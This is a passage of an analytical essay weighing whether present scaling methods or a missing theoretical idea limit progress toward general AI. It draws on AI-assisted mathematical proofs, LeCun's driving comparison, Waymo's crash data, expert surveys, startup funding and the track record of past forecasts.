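OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture goes further. The conjecture concerns systems of simple equations, each linking two unknowns. According to the conjecture, even if some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Aaronson (2026) says in *Podcast about the Topic* that OpenAI released the proof in early October with hundreds of other results, and that almost no human had understood any of them at the time. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the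 conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks studying the proof with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra.

Moshkovitz thinks of the AI system's innovation as a new code, "Hadamard with a noise test". Such a code stores a message with so much redundancy that a reader can detect errors by sampling a few places. She also found smaller ingredients that she finds interesting in their own right. A new construction that solves an old problem is a new concept in a modest sense, so AI systems have evidently produced some new concepts. But the original write-up was so hard to read that Moshkovitz did much of the work of isolating the code and explaining its purpose.

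The Riemann proof may contain more. In March, before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao said, as quoted by Understanding AI, that the problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's outline suggests a connection between Stepanov's multiplicity and chains of theta lifts. Planck and Einstein changed what physicists thought the world was made of, and neither this connection nor the new code resembles that. Chandra and colleagues know of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an autonomous agent. Agents have been capable of such work for only a few months, so this is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

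### Twenty hours behind the wheel

After Elon Musk said the Riemann proof marked the arrival of superintelligence, Yann LeCun replied that cars still cannot drive themselves everywhere, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. Developers have billions of hours of driving data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. NDTV (2026) also quotes the objection that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training.

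The objection has some force, since a 17-year-old who is awake 16 hours a day has spent about 100,000 hours seeing, moving and watching other people. But a billion hours of driving data is still 10,000 times as much. Evolution may account for some of the difference, as Amodei suggests for language, but people still learn to drive from far less experience of their own.

LeCun's comparison is about how efficiently a system learns, and it is weak evidence about how well the system can eventually perform. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that, in Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. At 13,000 miles a year, one person would need more than 20,000 years to drive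 270 million miles. A method that learns slowly has therefore produced cars that drive more safely than most people, at least where Waymo operates.

Waymo's cars also illustrate LeCun's point. Fortune reports that on 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways when driverless, after several entered a closed construction area and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. A new driver who had never seen a police roadblock would normally know to stop at one. Such situations are too rare to affect an average over millions of miles much, but a car meant to drive anywhere has to handle them.

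Inefficient learning does little harm when developers can supply enough practice, but it limits performance when the relevant experience is rare or slow to collect. Household work has both problems. No collection of recorded touch is comparable to the text on the web, and a robot practising with crockery takes real time and breaks things. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to give computers adult reasoning than a small child's perception and movement, which evolution had refined for far longer.

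Claude Fable 5.2 improved on robot tasks it had not explicitly trained for, which suggests that general training can make up for some of the missing practice. To measure how much, researchers could ask robots to clear the table in kitchens they have never seen and compare the number of attempts they need with that of an eight-year-old, who would usually succeed on the first.

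## What experts judge, and how earlier predictions fared

LeCun doubts that present methods will lead to general AI, as did most of the researchers who answered the best-known survey question on the subject. The question did not cover what they thought was missing.

### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general AI.

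The survey had 475 respondents. About two thirds worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. About 55% answered questions on reasoning, 31% on robots and other AI with a body, and 36% on *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter on how well AI's reputation matches its abilities. If the share for general AI was in the same range, the 76% represents about 110 to 200 people. People with strong opinions about general AI may also have been the most likely to choose that theme.

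TechSpot reported the result as the view of 475 researchers on "adding more computing power and data to current AI models", which is a narrow reading of "current AI approaches". While AAAI was preparing its report, between summer 2024 and spring 2025, developers began to get large gains from reinforcement learning and inference compute as well as from bigger pre-training runs. A respondent who counted those methods as current was judging a much broader set of approaches than one who thought only of bigger language models.

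People with very different beliefs could also have answered "unlikely". They include someone who thinks the field needs one more engineering idea as useful as the transformer, a follower of Deutsch, and even someone who thinks compute matters most but isn't quite enough. The survey therefore shows that few respondents believed known methods need only more resources, but it is weak evidence of how many believed that progress is limited by theory.

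In answer to one of AAAI's questions on reasoning, about 62% of respondents said that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic. This hints that many thought AI lacked symbolic techniques. Adding them would be an engineering change, not a theory of how minds create explanations. It is hard to say whether events have supported this view, because there is no agreed way to measure the symbolic share. Language models did much of the work on the famous proofs of 2026, but Lean, which checked them, is a symbolic program.

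### Surveys since then

No survey published in 2026 seems to have repeated AAAI's question. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a much larger sample of 4,260 researchers, but they did so in June and July 2024, had a response rate of only 7.6%, and asked mainly about risks and benefits. They think that asking researchers for forecasts treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, though a person could want that without expecting present methods to reach general AI.

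*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) contains the survey that comes closest to asking whether theory or scale limits progress. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts when general AI would arrive and what would enable or block it by 2040, but the summary gives only the predicted arrival dates.

Such dates depend heavily on what the question requires the machine to do. The table compares the 2026 panel with two surveys of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, one of 738 researchers in 2022 and one of 2,778 in 2023.

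| What AI would have to do | Year of survey | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outperform people at every task | 2022 | 2060 |
| Outperform people at every task | 2023 | 2047 |
| Automate all human labour | 2022 | 2164 |
| Automate all human labour | 2023 | 2116 |
| Outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 2026 | 2050 |

The 2022 and 2023 surveys were very similar, so the wording probably does not explain why the forecasts moved so much in a year. But Sarma and colleagues report that presenting the same definition differently can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the change from 2060 to 2047.

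The 2026 date assumes that general AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the panel would give even odds of general AI by roughly the late 2050s. Someone may give a late date because they expect chips and power stations to take a long time to build, so a late date does not show that they think an idea is missing.

A more direct judgement came in November 2026, when a long-running Stanford study of AI concluded that scaling is hitting limits (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The study also found that AI "is not yet paying its way", so some of those limits may be financial. No limit on ability had yet appeared in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 set a record the same month.

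### The positions and the money behind them

The heads of the largest AI companies mostly expect scale to keep bringing progress. Altman wrote in early 2025 that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view". Fortune (2025) observed that such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars companies are spending on computing hardware and energy. Anthropic's stock-market launch in November 2026 was the largest in history, according to Hindustan Times, and investors who bought the shares were betting partly on further returns to scale. The research group Epoch AI also emphasizes scale, writing in *AI in 2030* that "compute scaling is the key to AI progress", while also calling new methods and data important.

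Hassabis gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are missing, and said in the same interview that existing techniques might reach general AI "with some innovation". Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks the field has returned to research because the scale is already so big. LeCun and Silver have founded companies to pursue other methods, and Transformer reports that investors have funded these and similar firms.

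| Company | Approach | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | Predicting abstract states of the world | Over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | Trial and error, without human data | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | Models of the physical world | $1 billion |
| Odyssey (Oliver Cameron) | Models of the physical world | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs (Yuan Cao) | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |

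Together these companies have raised at least $3.3 billion, a tiny amount compared with what the industry spends on scaling. But the comparison understates interest in other methods, because the large companies are exploring them too. Google DeepMind is building models of the physical world, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new architectures.

None of the five companies is waiting for a breakthrough in philosophy. Cao's company comes closest to Thomas's position. He compares a language model to a net that always has holes, however densely its makers weave it, and he wants a system that can revise its own concepts after training. His company says that in an early demonstration its system suggested a layered lattice, like the scales of a butterfly's wing, for a sheet that had to be strong, flexible and light. Transformer's writer and her editor gave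 the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which designed something similar. Scientists had been publishing papers on such lattices for decades, so the demonstration does not show that the new approach can find ideas a language model can't.

All of these experts have something to gain from being right. Investors would have less reason to fund AMI Labs if they thought language models were enough. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, joked that soon "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding". University researchers, who made up most of AAAI's respondents, can rarely afford frontier-size training runs, so their work counts for more if ideas matter most.

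The best check on such interests is whether an expert held a view before it was profitable, or holds it when it isn't. LeCun was already saying that scaling language models would not be enough while he worked at Meta, which was spending heavily on them. Amodei wrote down his scaling hypothesis in 2017, before Anthropic existed. Hassabis still gives even odds that something important is missing, although his company sells scaled-up models.

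### Predictions that scale would fall short

Experts' past predictions are a better guide than their confidence, provided the predictions were precise enough to be proven wrong. Deutsch wrote in 2012 that the field of general AI had made "no progress whatever during the entire six decades of its existence". That claim was about the past, and nobody could refute it without first agreeing with him on what counts as progress. He also forecast that AI would not approach human creativity, but this could not clearly be proven wrong until 2025, when he accepted Altman's quantum-gravity test, which no model has passed.

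LeCun told the news agency AFP in February 2025 that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs". Almost no result could disprove this prediction because of the word "just". Developers have since combined larger models with reinforcement learning, tools and memory, so if one of these systems became a general AI, he could say that scaling alone had not produced it. His comparisons with a 17-year-old driver and an eight-year-old child are more useful because someone could turn them into tests.

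In *Breaking news*, a post about a preprint from 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, argued that they have trouble with cases outside the range of their training examples and that there will never be enough data to cover all such cases. He wrote that this was why "driverless cars are still just demos" and why language models "will never be reliable". The remark about cars now looks wrong, given Waymo's driverless service, although its cars' trouble with police roadblocks does fit his explanation. His claim about reliability cannot be refuted as it stands, because he did not say what error rate would count as reliable.

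The preprint found that models needed exponentially more data for each equal gain in performance. Supporters of scaling also expect diminishing returns, which their own formulas predict. They disagree with Marcus about whether developers can afford further gains and whether other kinds of training can replace the missing data.

In 2024 François Chollet said on Patel's podcast that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". He thought language models were a dead end for general AI and were taking money away from other approaches (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). Nobody can check how the field would have developed without OpenAI. However, the sharp rise in scores on his own ARC-AGI tests counts against his view of language models, though it does not refute it, because high scores on those tests are not the same as general AI.

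### Predictions that scale would soon be enough

Forecasts of general AI have often been pushed back. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that Elon Musk forecast fully self-driving cars nearly every year from 2015 to 2025, and that Amodei has repeatedly put powerful AI two to three years away. The commenter suspects that technology executives keep moving their predictions so that the breakthrough always stays the same number of years away.

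Musk's forecasts for self-driving cars were precise, and the early ones proved too optimistic about the date. Those errors don't show that the cars needed a new theory. Waymo's success suggests that they mainly needed more time, data and engineering, at least for city streets.

Amodei said that general AI "could come as early as 2026". Because he said only that it "could", he won't have been wrong if it doesn't arrive by then, but 2026 is almost over. In his essay on policy from that year, he still expected to need another year or two of scaling.

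Greg Brockman's statements are harder to score because he named no test that could show them to be wrong. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him as saying earlier in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" and that general AI would clearly arrive within a couple of years. By September he thought it had arrived. Marcus complained in a 2025 lecture that he had been hearing for 25 years that a little more data would solve the problem next year.

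### Forecasts that progress overtook

People who forecast results on particular tests have tended instead to underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) did so on the MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY benchmarks.

Something similar happened during the institute's 2026 survey. METR, a testing organisation, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would take. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, so more than four fifths of the expected rise had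 come within three weeks.

Mathematics produced the largest surprises. Hindustan Times reports that some forecasters had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproven until 2035, but it was proved in November 2026. That October, Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might prove it together by 2050. He was technically right, but the proof came 24 years before that date.

A forecast about the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize, bears more directly on whether an idea was missing. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of them by 2040. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, in September 2026, and the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. This is consistent with a 60% forecast,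 but most of the panel probably did not expect it within about a year.

Some forecasters who gave low probabilities for such a result argued that language models match patterns and lack the deep creativity the problems require, so mathematicians would have to wait for entirely new architectures. Unlike most people who claim that an idea is missing, these forecasters named a task they thought present methods could not do, and Claude's part in the Riemann proof refuted their claim. Alpöge guided the work and Lean checked it, but the forecasters' question covered substantial help from AI as well as solutions that AI found alone.
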